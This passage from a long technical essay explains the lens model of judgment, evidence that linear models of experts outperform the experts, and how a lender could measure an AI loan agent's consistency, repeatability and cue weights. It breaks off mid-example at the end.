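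The most important correction was for measurement error. If an officer rates the same applications twice and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.81, the random variation in them limits how closely either set can correlate with anything else. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of this retest reliability, so an achievement of 0.45 becomes 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50. Kaufmann and colleagues used reliabilities from the studies themselves where they could. For medical studies that gave none, they used 0.73, an average from earlier research, and for education, psychology and a mixed group of other fields they assumed 0.90. They also corrected for unreliable criteria, differences in sample size and continuous quantities that researchers had reduced to two categories.

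| Judges | Achievement (r_a) | Matching (G) | Consistency (R_s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.39 → 0.45 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.85 |
| Experts | 0.37 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.71 | 0.83 → 0.92 |
| Students | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.78 |

The figure before each arrow is corrected only for sample size, and the one after it includes all the corrections. R_e rose from 0.73 to 0.81. The uncorrected averages are close to those of Karelaia and Hogarth for environments without practice, where r_a was 0.44, G 0.70 and R_s 0.77. Kaufmann and Athanasou's earlier *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (2009), which did not correct for measurement error, reported mean achievement of 0.42. The corrections also raised the estimated accuracy of models that replace judges, which Kaufmann and Wittmann examined again in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*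 (2016).

The contrast between experts and students remained after the corrections. Experts were more consistent than students, but they did not match the environment better and were about equally accurate. The two meta-analyses share many of their studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Kaufmann and colleagues found only one study that tested experts and students on the same tasks, with two expert weather forecasters and two students.

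The corrections also showed that flaws in the studies could account for all of the variation in R_s between tasks, but only 37% of the variation in G. On this evidence, people are about equally consistent from one task to another, but the quality of their rules varies. The finding about consistency is fragile, however. When Kaufmann and colleagues added estimated results for studies that might have been carried out but never published, the mean R_s fell to 0.66 and most of the variation returned. They warn that this method may work badly when studies differ as much as these do.

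A more basic problem with the correction is that retest reliability is part of what R_s is supposed to measure. Physicians and other medical judges had an R_s of 0.81 before correction and 0.96 after it. The higher figure describes how well a weighted sum would fit their judgments if they always gave the same patient the same rating. It suggests that most of their departures from a linear rule were random rather than the result of a consistent nonlinear rule. But physicians' ratings of the same patient do vary, and this inconsistency, which the lower figure includes, limited their accuracy. For students judging educational outcomes, the corrected R_s was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the correction must sometimes be too strong.

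None of these corrections accounts for overfitting, in which a regression with many cues and few cases fits chance patterns. If a judge gives random ratings, the expected value of R_s² is the number of cues divided by one less than the number of cases. Two of the studies in the 2013 meta-analysis asked professionals to predict violence by 40 psychiatric patients from 19 cues. With those numbers, random ratings would give an R_s² of about 19/39, or an R_s of about 0.70.

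This problem affects the most striking result in the meta-analysis, that experts in psychology had an R_s of 0.85 but a G of only 0.17. Unless the researchers used fewer cues in their regressions or adjusted for overfitting, chance patterns account for some of the experts' apparent consistency in applying a nearly useless rule. The same patterns would make both formulas less accurate and push G towards zero. The experts' judgments were poor regardless, because their achievement, which is calculated without a regression, was 0.10. But with so few cases for each cue, we cannot tell how much of the failure came from lack of knowledge and how much from inconsistency. A lender with three cues and a thousand old loans would have much less of this problem, because random ratings would produce an R_s of only about 0.05.

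## Replacing experts with models of their own judgments

People lose accuracy when they depart from their own rule, so a lender might make better decisions by replacing a loan officer with a model of the officer's rule. The lender would ask an experienced officer to rate a few hundred applications, fit a regression to the ratings, and use the resulting formula to rate new applicants. Psychologists call this *bootstrapping*, a word statisticians use for an unrelated method of resampling data. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) explains that the model applies the expert's rules consistently. Three studies found that such models improved companies' production decisions.

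A lender that replaces a loan officer with a model of the officer's ratings discards the residual of every rating without knowing whether it came from fatigue or from something the officer rightly noticed.

The lender needs no record of defaults to do this, which matters in a new market where the first loans may take years to go bad. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) addresses such situations, including that of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from telephone interviews how likely callers are to kill themselves, and only occasionally learns what happened to them. Boredom, fatigue and illness change the psychologist's answers, and Goldberg reasoned that this random error can only reduce accuracy. A formula fitted to the judgments should apply the psychologist's strategy without that error.

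### Clinicians and an admissions committee

Goldberg needed a task with known answers to test the idea, so he used data from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl had collected the results of 861 psychiatric patients, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives each patient 11 scores. He had also asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every patient from least to most psychotic using these scores. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum cannot represent, so the task seemed hard for linear models.

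Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's ratings and compared both the clinician and the model with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for their models. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they came from. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, the model was more accurate than the clinician in 86% of the comparisons. With only 86 patients to fit and 775 to test, the model was still more accurate in 72%.

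Robyn Dawes reported a similar result in 1971 for graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. As he recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), faculty members rated 111 psychology students on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The cues were each student's admissions test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ones, and a linear model of the committee's ratings correlated 0.25 with them.

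This comparison is weak evidence by itself. Dawes could use only 23 of the students to calculate the 0.19, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. With so few cases, a correlation of that size has a standard error of about 0.2. The committee had also chosen these students, so the applicants it rated poorly were missing from the data, which probably made its ratings look less accurate than they were.

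A larger study by Wiggins and Kohen, also from 1971, avoided both problems. Eighty graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten cues. The predictors' average accuracy was 0.33, while that of their models was 0.50, and each of the 80 models was more accurate than the student it was based on.

### When the model beats the judge

Goldberg used the lens model equation to work out when this should happen. The model's accuracy is G × R_e, the achievement of a judge with an R_s of 1. Subtracting the judge's actual achievement gives the gain:

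gain = G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_s²) × √(1 − R_e²)

The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by following the linear rule imperfectly, and the second reflects knowledge the judge has that the rule leaves out. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, Camerer's 1981 review of bootstrapping measured success by the same difference.

The model wins when the first term is larger than the second. To find the value of C at which they are equal, divide both by the two square roots. Because 1 − R_s² equals (1 − R_s) × (1 + R_s), the condition simplifies to

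C < G × [R_e / √(1 − R_e²)] × √[(1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s)]

For the agent in the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.90 × 1.33 × 0.33, which gives the same limit of 0.40 as before. The averages in studies of people are far lower.

The limit depends heavily on how predictable the outcome is. If R_e were 0.40, which is closer to what a lender might see with real defaults, the limit would fall to 0.13. In a noisy task, the linear rule is less accurate and leaves more of the outcome unexplained, some of which a perceptive judge might explain. The agent that gave high ratings only to applicants with both a high debt and a missed payment had a C of 0.27, above its limit of about 0.12, so a weighted sum fitted to its ratings was less accurate than the agent.

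At the average values for Goldberg's clinicians (G of 0.68, R_s of 0.77 and R_e of 0.46), C was 0.08, below the limit of 0.13. The clinicians knew something that the linear models missed, but it added less accuracy than they lost by departing from their linear rules. In one group of 181 patients, where G was only 0.24 and C was 0.19, the typical clinician was more accurate than the model (0.20 against 0.13). A lender considering bootstrapping cannot calculate G, R_e or C without outcomes, yet bootstrapping is most useful when it has none.

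### How much accuracy the models gain

Across the task environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, the models had a mean accuracy of 0.64 and the judges 0.55. Replacing judges with their models raised accuracy by 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. The gain was 0.10 when the experimenters supplied the cues and 0.05 when the judges had to find or assess them. Both differences remained when Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for other task features. These differences suggest that expertise lets people use information in nonlinear ways that the model cannot capture, and that finding the cues may be the key to good performance.

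Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis favours the models in two ways. They did not test the formulas on new cases, although they regard that as the only real test. They also entered zero for C where it was unreported, and when C is zero and G is positive, a model cannot be less accurate than the person it models. They say these zeros are probably why the gain was larger in the laboratory than in the field.

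Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges received feedback and found a smaller average gain of 0.07 over 52 tasks. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the 95% confidence interval for experts, from −0.07 to 0.10, includes zero. They report that the models did better in 42 tasks, but their list of results shows 35 gains, 6 ties and 11 losses. The largest losses, of 0.14 to 0.19, come from a study in which clinicians and students judged intelligence from ten inkblot scores. It had only 30 cases, too few to estimate ten weights well. At the other extreme, two gains of about 0.7 come from one study of eight students.

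When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of 44 tasks for measurement error and other flaws, the gain rose to 0.23, but this figure seems to compare corrected models with uncorrected judges. The 2013 meta-analysis used the same tasks, and its corrected averages for G and R_e imply a model accuracy of 0.77 × 0.81, or 0.62. This is 0.23 above the judges' uncorrected achievement of 0.39, but only 0.17 above their corrected achievement of 0.45. One reason to leave the judges uncorrected is that, unlike a formula, they vary from day to day. But some of the corrections, such as the one for unreliable criteria, are unrelated to the judge and should apply to both models and judges.

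The order of the two groups was also reversed in the subset, with a corrected gain of 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. The corrections did not cause the reversal, because experts already had the larger gain in the subset before them (0.13 versus 0.02). It remains unclear which group benefits more.

One disputed case is a 1976 study by Robert Libby, which Dawes describes. In it, 43 loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and linear models of their judgments were right about 72%. Libby concluded that bootstrapping had failed, perhaps because the judges were highly skilled. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios were very unevenly distributed, with a few extreme values. An officer might sensibly treat a huge ratio as merely good, while a linear model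 gives it credit in proportion to its size. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. The officers' judgments had not changed, so the different result came from how the researchers coded the ratios. A single ratio, of assets to liabilities, was more accurate than both the officers and their models, classifying 80% of the firms correctly.

### Formulas with random weights

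The usual explanation for these gains is that experts know the right rule but apply it badly. Dawes wrote in 1971 that a model will extract a decision maker's valid principles even if the person follows them poorly. An admissions officer might weight test scores and grades correctly but also be influenced by headaches, boredom or the quality of the last few applications. The regression would filter these influences out.

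A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) quoted that explanation and added, "I was wrong." Comparing a judge with the judge's model shows that the model is better, but not that the judge's weights are the reason. Perhaps almost any sensible linear formula would have beaten the judge. To find out, Dawes compared the models with equally consistent formulas whose weights came from a random number generator.

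Dawes put all the cues on a common scale and reversed some where necessary so that a higher value always pointed to a higher outcome. For loans, this would mean counting low income, high debt and many missed payments as signs of default. A computer then drew a random number for each cue from a normal distribution, dropped any minus sign and used the result as the weight. It built 10,000 such formulas for each dataset. The table gives the average correlation with the outcome, which Dawes reported in 1979 from work with Bernard Corrigan.

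| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, judged by clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon, predicted by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
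| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses, estimated by volunteers | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random formulas matched or beat the judges in every task. They beat the models of the judges in three tasks out of five and lost narrowly in the other two. Giving every cue the same weight was better still. (It has to beat the average random formula, for the same reason that averaging several erratic ratings beats a typical single one.)

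These results also change how to interpret a given value of G. R_e is the same for the random formulas and the models of the judges, so dividing the accuracy of each by R_e gives its matching index, G. In the first four tasks, the random formulas have an average G of between 0.65 and 0.74, and the models of the judges range from 0.46 to 0.72. A judge with a G of 0.70 may therefore know little more than whether each cue raises or lowers the predicted outcome. Before a lender concludes that an agent knows how to weigh debt against missed payments, it should check how well random weights would do on the same applicants.

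Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank people in a similar order. Suppose one formula counts missed payments twice as much as debt, and another counts debt twice as much as missed payments. If the two cues are unrelated and on the same scale, the formulas' predictions have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues have a correlation of 0.50, that rises to 0.93, because an applicant who is high on one is usually high on the other. Researchers call this a *flat maximum*, meaning that moving some way from the best weights reduces accuracy only a little. Getting a cue's direction wrong reduces it far more. If the right formula adds the two cues equally and a mistaken one subtracts debt from missed payments, their predictions have a correlation of zero when the cues are unrelated.

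In 1972, Dawes concluded that bootstrapping may be just another demonstration that linear formulas predict better than people do, but was not quite ready to give up the "beautiful Pythagorean idea" that a model distils the essence of an expert's skill.

### What is left of the experts' knowledge

Models with random weights still depend on human knowledge, because somebody has to choose the cues and decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan thought this was the important part, and that the trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But a regression on the features the same doctors had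 coded did predict survival, which means the doctors saw the relevant signs but could not combine them into a useful rating.

The random formulas do not remove the evidence of inconsistency either. They bear on G, the quality of the judge's weights, but the gap between a judge and the judge's own model also depends on R_s and C, and it exists whether the weights are good or mediocre. The part of the usual explanation that credits experts with skillful weighting has to be dropped. In these tasks the typical expert knew which facts mattered and in which direction, then lost accuracy by departing from even that simple rule.

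A linear model of a clinician could be more accurate than the clinician because it removes random variation, or because it removes steady but mistaken nonlinear habits, such as always treating one pattern of scores as a sign of psychosis when it isn't. Goldberg's data allow a partial test, because averaging the judgments of all 29 clinicians removes much of the random variation without making the judgments linear. The averaged judgments had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the typical clinician and 0.31 for the typical model. Most of the improvement in the linear part came from R_s, which rose from 0.77 to 0.89, while G rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. A linear model fitted to the averaged judgments was slightly less accurate than the judgments themselves, at 0.33.

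Averaging therefore provides much of the benefit of bootstrapping without a linear model, which suggests that unsteady judgment was a large part of the problem. But averaging across 29 clinicians also cancels some of their personal habits. Separating the two effects would require each clinician to judge the same patients many times, which is laborious with people but easy with software. Averaging also takes more work than using a formula, because every clinician has to judge every patient.

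Some experts also had very good weights, which the averages obscure. In Goldberg's study, the most accurate clinician's model reached 0.43, compared with 0.34 for equal weights and 0.46 for the best possible linear formula. Weights mattered in this task, and at least one clinician had found nearly the right ones, but the typical clinician would have been better replaced by equal weights.

Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, compared people with several simple rules for choosing the better of two options. One rule weighted all the cues equally, and another relied on the single best cue. People generally did worse than the appropriate simple rule unless both their matching and their consistency were high. But choosing the appropriate rule takes some knowledge of the task. Equal weights suit a lender whose three cues matter about equally, but they would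 work badly if missed payments mattered far more than the other two.

A lender that knows how past loans turned out can fit the formula directly to those outcomes. Dawes says regression weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue to outperform equal weights on new cases, which for three cues is only 45 to 60 past loans. With 861 patients and 11 scores, a regression fitted to the diagnoses had an accuracy of 0.46 on new cases, well above that of the typical clinician's model.

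Without outcomes, the ratings give the lender little basis for deciding whose judgments to model. The most consistent expert may not be the most accurate, since consistency (R_s) had no relationship to accuracy among Goldberg's 29 clinicians.

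## Fitting the lens model to an AI agent

The main gap in the human studies is that they rarely recorded how much a judge's answers varied on identical evidence. The lender can measure this for an AI agent by rerunning it on the same cases. The rest of the procedure can be copied from the one used for people, which psychologists call judgement analysis, though each step needs some extra care with software. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applied judgement analysis to nurses.

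### Choosing the cases and the cues

The lender starts with old loans whose outcomes it knows. They should resemble the applications the agent will face, including in the share that default. If defaulters score one standard deviation higher than other borrowers on some measure of risk, the correlation between score and default is 0.45 in a sample that is half defaults and only 0.29 in a sample with 10% defaults. Results from a balanced sample therefore look too good. The lender also knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so its results will describe applicants who had passed a loan officer's screening.

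An agent may have seen the test cases and their outcomes in its training data. Laubrock guarded against this by using unpublished chat messages that students had written for the study. A lender's private records offer similar protection, unlike a public credit dataset.

The lender then lists the cues and records each one as a number, using the same list for both regressions. If the evidence is text, someone has to code it as numbers. In *Whose Alignment?*, a language model read court cases and followed a codebook to mark 45 features as present or absent. Coding errors make both regressions fit worse because they use the wrong values.

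The lender should also record the exact model, instructions and tools. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that test evidence may stop being valid when any of these changes, so each new model version needs a new measurement.

### Running the agent and fitting the formulas

The agent rates every application several times from the same frozen file. Each run starts in a fresh session, because an agent that can see its earlier rating may repeat it. For each run, the lender fits one regression to the ratings and another to the defaults, then calculates R_s, R_e, G and C as before. It then averages the results across runs. Averaging the ratings first would give a higher R_s, but that figure would describe an agent that always rates each applicant several times and averages the ratings.

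The lender then checks the formulas on loans that weren't used to fit them. It divides the loans into ten groups, fits both formulas to nine of them and predicts the ratings and defaults in the tenth. After repeating this with each group held out in turn, it has a predicted rating and a predicted default for every loan from formulas fitted without that loan. The correlation between predicted and actual defaults is the held-out R_e, and the correlation between predicted and actual ratings is the held-out R_s. The correlation between the two sets of predictions is the held-out G. Loans to the same customer belong in the same group, because otherwise the formulas could be tested on customers whose other loans were used to fit them.

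This check can change the results a lot. Laubrock predicted whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 chat messages from 34 cues, and R_e fell from 0.56 to 0.40 on held-out messages. With 1,600 hotel reviews and 15 cues, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55. Chance alone would give an R of about 0.34 with 34 cues and 300 cases, and about 0.10 with 15 cues and 1,600 cases. Tucker's equation holds exactly only for the original fit, because its derivation drops terms that are guaranteed to be zero only when the weights are the best fit to the same cases. The lender should therefore keep both the original and the held-out results.

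It should keep the weights too, since they are not part of the equation, as *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* notes.

### Splitting consistency into linearity and repeatability

Repeated runs make it possible to separate the two things that lower R_s. Let M be the average rating that the agent would give an application over a very large number of runs, and let e be the amount by which a single run differs from it:

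rating = M + e

For every application, e averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with M and with all the cues. If the runs are independent, e in one run is also uncorrelated with e in another. The covariance between two runs is then simply the variance of M, and the correlation between them is

r = Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(e))

This correlation is the agent's *repeatability*. M therefore has a standard deviation of √r × s_s, where s_s is the standard deviation of the ratings from a single run.

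Because e is uncorrelated with the cues, the weighted sum that best predicts M is also the one that best predicts the single ratings. Call its multiple correlation with M the agent's *linearity*, L. The formula's predictions have a standard deviation of L times that of M, or L × √r × s_s. R_s is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by s_s, so

R_s = L × √r

The agent in the worked example had an R_s of 0.80. This could come from an L of 0.95 and an r of 0.71, or from an L of 0.80 and perfect repeatability. The table compares an agent with the first combination to three other agents.

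| Agent | Linearity (L) | Repeatability (r) | Consistency (R_s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the right weights, with as much random variation as signal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Worked example | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gives a high rating only for high debt and a missed payment together | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Gives high ratings to applicants with very little or very much debt | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last agent might regard people who have never borrowed as untested and people with large debts as overstretched. If debts are spread symmetrically around the middle, the best-fitting straight line through its ratings is flat and R_s is zero.

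Since L cannot exceed 1, r is always at least R_s². If R_s is 0.95, repeatability must be at least 0.90, but if R_s is low, repeatability could be low or high. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected R_s for measurement error, they were in effect solving the same equation for L. For many studies they had to assume a value of r, whereas the lender can measure r for an agent.

The split also shows what better repeatability is worth. Random variation is unrelated to whether the applicant defaults, so the covariance between rating and outcome is the same as the covariance between M and the outcome. Only the spread of the ratings differs, which gives

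r_a = √r × (the achievement of M)

In the worked example, perfect repeatability would raise achievement from 0.576 to 0.576 / √0.71, or 0.68. Making the agent's rule fully linear as well would raise it to 0.72, but only because C is zero here. Removing random variation helps regardless of C, as long as the agent's average rating is better than chance. The lender can also measure r without knowing any outcomes or listing any cues.

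### How many cases and runs

Each loan has only one outcome, however often the agent rates it, so extra runs do nothing to improve the estimate of R_e. G needs many cases as well. Take an agent with the perfect linear rule and no random variation, whose true G is 1. The default formula that the lender fits will contain some estimation error, and with k cues and n cases this lowers the measured G to about

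R_e / √(R_e² + (1 − R_e²) × k/n)

If R_e is 0.40, which is plausible for loans, the results are:

| Number of cues | 100 cases | 300 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

With 30 cues and 100 loans, a perfect agent would seem to have serious gaps in its knowledge. About 100 cases per cue keeps the error small. The human studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected averaged only 88 judgments per judge, but their outcomes were much more predictable. At their mean R_e of 0.79, ten cues and 88 cases would give a measured G of 0.97.

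Two runs per application are enough to estimate repeatability for the whole sample. With 1,000 applications and a true r of 0.71, the standard error is about 0.016. A lender limited to 5,000 runs is therefore better off rating 1,000 applications five times each than 100 applications fifty times each.

Finding out which individual requests get unstable answers takes far more runs. In an experiment from *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a DeepSeek model decided each request four times. It approved 65 of them between one and three times, so they looked like close calls. Over 34 further decisions on each request, only 24 of the 65 stayed between 25% and 75% approval. Such a drop is expected when researchers select cases on so few runs, because a request that a model approves 10% of the time has a 34% chance of getting a mixed result in four tries.

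### Yes/no answers

A yes/no outcome causes little trouble, because Tucker's equation still holds exactly when defaults count as 1 and repayments as 0.

An agent that answers only "approve" or "reject" is harder to measure. It might score every applicant with the same weighted sum and reject everyone above a cut-off. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the agent rejects half of the applicants, the score's correlation with the decision is only 0.80. If it rejects one in ten, the correlation is 0.58. The agent would seem inconsistent only because it can give just two answers.

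The simplest solution is to ask the agent for a rating as well as a decision, though this may change how it decides. Another is to run the agent many times on each application and use the share of approvals as its rating. This works only for applications on which the agent's answer varies between runs.

Researchers can also read the probabilities that a language model assigns to the possible answers. Laubrock took the difference between the log probabilities of "AI" and "human", and averaged it over both orders of the two options to cancel any preference for the one named first. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) converts a model's probabilities into log-odds, then splits them into parts for the item, the judge, changes in the prompt or answer order, and what remains. Such probabilities give a fine-grained measure of preference, but they leave out the variation added when the model samples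 an answer. They are also less useful for an agent that reasons at length before answering, because its final probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run. The lender has to repeat the whole run to see how much those probabilities vary.

*Whose Alignment?* instead uses logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a "yes" from the cues. This method suits yes-or-no answers better, but its predictions are not weighted sums of the cues, so the middle terms in the derivation of Tucker's equation may not be zero. The four lens model terms then describe accuracy only approximately.

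For yes/no choices, researchers often report the share of a model's new decisions that a fitted formula predicts correctly, a rough counterpart of R_s. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), such a formula predicted 78% of a language model's choices in a drug task and 83% in a policy task. Coin flips would get half of the choices right. A rule that gave all the attributes equal weight predicted 70% and 69%, so the fitted weights added 8 and 15 percentage points.

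### What researchers have measured so far

*Whose Alignment?* resembles the loan example. It compares a language model's weights with an organization's by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

One part covers 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. The similarity between the court's weights and those of ten language models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and did not follow the models' price or general benchmark scores. Models with more similar weights agreed with the court's decisions more often (a correlation of 0.85 across models and three sets of instructions). When the instructions described the court's weights, the similarity for GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70.

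The other part uses a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, each described by 20 cues and labelled a good or bad risk. On a balanced sample of 600, five models' decisions matched the labels in 44% to 54% of cases, while a regression on the cues reached 71.5%. The models' cue weights were almost unrelated to the bank's, with similarities between −0.25 and 0.06. The cues still predicted the models' own decisions very well. The formula fitted to each model's decisions ranked a random applicant the model had labelled a good risk above a random one it had labelled a bad risk 91% to 94% of the time. The corresponding figure for the bank's labels was 78%.

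In lens model terms, these models were consistent but had the wrong rule for this bank. A simple formula predicted their decisions so well that little of their disagreement with the labels can have been random. Their decisions also differed greatly from one another. DeepSeek-v3.2 called 5.5% of the applicants good risks and GPT-5.4-mini called 68% good, but both had similarly poor accuracy.

The weights also showed which of the bank's priorities the models adopted, which accuracy would have missed. When the researchers told the models how the bank had weighted the cues, the share of weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the share on loan duration rose from 0.06 to 0.18. But the models did not adopt the bank's reliance on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. That weight fell in four models and stayed the same in the fifth. The models' own descriptions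 were a poor guide to the weights they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, although its decisions made little use of it.

Two features of the study limit the comparison with G. The study treats the labels as the bank's past decisions, so a low similarity shows that the agent disagrees with the bank, not necessarily that it doesn't know who will default. Cosine similarity also compares weights, whereas G compares predictions, and the two are equal only when the cues are uncorrelated and on a common scale. The agent that looked only at debt when only missed payments mattered had a G of 0.80, but its cosine similarity would be 0.

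Other researchers have measured repeatability without fitting a lens model. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two language models read company documents and decide whether the company's outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish. The documents were 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large US firms. When the models read the same document again, the decision changed for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. This rate differed considerably between the two models, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points for the filings.

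These figures probably understate how often a decision based on one run would change, because each decision here combined three. Pairs of single readings agreed about 90% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.84 for filings and 0.82 for calls. If we treat kappa as a rough stand-in for r, its square root is a little over 0.9, so random variation would reduce these models' achievement by less than a tenth. That loss is modest on average, but an investor who asks twice has about a one in ten chance of getting different answers.

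*One Size Fits None* (2026) covers the judge's side of the lens in another financial task. It fits models that use a client's age, income, risk tolerance and other details to predict how a language model would divide the client's money among types of investment. The recommendations depended mainly on clients' self-reported risk tolerance. The analysis does not include outcomes, so it shows that few of the client's circumstances affected the advice, but not whether the advice was good.

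High consistency can be a fault. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies Brunswik's ideas to language models that play survey respondents. Real people's answers are partly predictable from their recorded attributes and partly individual. The models left out the individual part and gave too much weight to attributes related in meaning to the question. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) checks whether a recommendation obeys the investor's constraints, which the lens model does not do. It measures this separately from stability and agreement with a baseline, since a recommendation can agree with the baseline and still be impossible to carry out.

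Laubrock goes furthest towards a full lens model analysis, calculating all the terms of Tucker's equation for language models that judged chat messages and hotel reviews. For the reviews, the models' G ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. However, the study was designed to compare stages of training, not model sizes. Its models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and only one family, Gemma 3, appears in two sizes. After training as assistants, both Gemma 3 models weighted the cues of the chat messages the wrong way round, with a held-out G of −0.49 for the smaller and −0.58 for the larger. The appendix on the lens model gives no values for R_s, and the study has no measure of repeatability because the answers came from probabilities.

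As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published all the terms together with repeatability across the sizes or generations of a model family, so researchers have only indirect evidence so far on whether knowledge grows faster than consistency.

### Agents that choose and change their own cues

The loan agent has so far received a fixed file. In practice it might search a credit register, read bank statements and decide when it has seen enough. Any cue it finds that the lender has not listed ends up in the residual, so R_s may fall and C may rise, as happened with human judges who found their own cues. In *One Size Fits None*, the client's details generally predicted the recommendations less well when the model could search the web. The searches may have added useful information or just random variation, and one run per client is not enough to tell which. If repeated runs give very similar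 recommendations, the model is consistently using something outside the list.

The lender can find out where the variation arises by measuring repeatability in two ways. In one test, the agent searches afresh each time. In the other, the lender saves what the agent found in one run and has the agent rate it repeatedly. If r is 0.71 with new searches and 0.90 with saved ones, 10% of the variance in the ratings comes from the rating step and 19% from the searches. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) uses a similar test on a model that writes advice and then translates it into numbers. The researchers kept the written advice fixed and repeated the translation five times.

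Agents also rewrite their own evidence, often by summarizing a long document and then working from the summary. When Lee and colleagues replaced filings with short summaries from a simple prompt, the decision changed for 31.5% of the filings, compared with 7.0% on rereading the originals. The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats. Facts that put the results in context made up 25% of the originals and 9% of the summaries. A lender that fitted the lens model to the original files would count these changed decisions as inconsistency in the judge, although most of the changes came from the summarizing that preceded the judgment.

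The lens model is harder to fit when the agent's actions affect the outcome. For example, a loan agent might offer a risky applicant a smaller loan, which the applicant then repays. R_e now depends on the agent's actions as well as on the applicants and the cues. Old records cannot fully replace a live test here, because they show only how borrowers did on the terms a loan officer gave them.

Memory also makes the model harder to fit. Pan and colleagues describe agents whose later behaviour depends on stored task records, permissions and the effects of earlier actions. For such an agent, the second application is not a separate case if the first changed what the agent remembers. The lender can save everything available to the agent just before a rating, treat that saved state as the case, and rerun the rating from it as often as needed. But this measures one decision at a time, so two agents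 may rate saved states equally well even though one gets into bad states more often.

Many tasks have no common list of cues. An agent that repairs software may find the decisive evidence in an error message for one bug and in an old design document for the next. A researcher could record general features, such as the length of the program, but would learn little from their weights about how the agent found the fault. Without shared cues, nobody can calculate G, L or R_e. Researchers can still measure success and repeatability, and some benchmarks already run each task several times. If researchers have access to the network itself, they can also test whether it encodes evidence that the agent's answer does not reflect.

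## When a model recognizes evidence but does not use it

Researchers can find out whether a model has recognized a piece of evidence by asking it or examining its internal state. Sometimes a model recognizes the evidence but doesn't use it in its answer. People tend to say that such a model knows something but fails to apply it, which can mean two different things in lens model terms.

Suppose default depends equally on debt and missed payments, and the two cues are unrelated and on the same scale. When asked, two agents reply that both cues matter. The first never counts missed payments in its ratings. It follows its rule perfectly, so its R_s is 1, but its G is only 0.71. The second always gives debt its proper weight but counts missed payments in only half of its runs, at random. Its G is 0.95, because its average rule still includes both cues, and its R_s is 0.91. Only the second agent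 would gain from averaging several runs.

G therefore reflects only the knowledge an agent uses in its judgments. An agent that can explain why missed payments matter but never counts them has the same G as an agent that doesn't know they matter. Researchers who could distinguish consistent neglect of evidence from erratic use have mostly found consistent neglect.

### Two sources and their track records

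Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. The scenario also includes the outcomes of eight earlier reports from each source. One source was right seven times and the other four.

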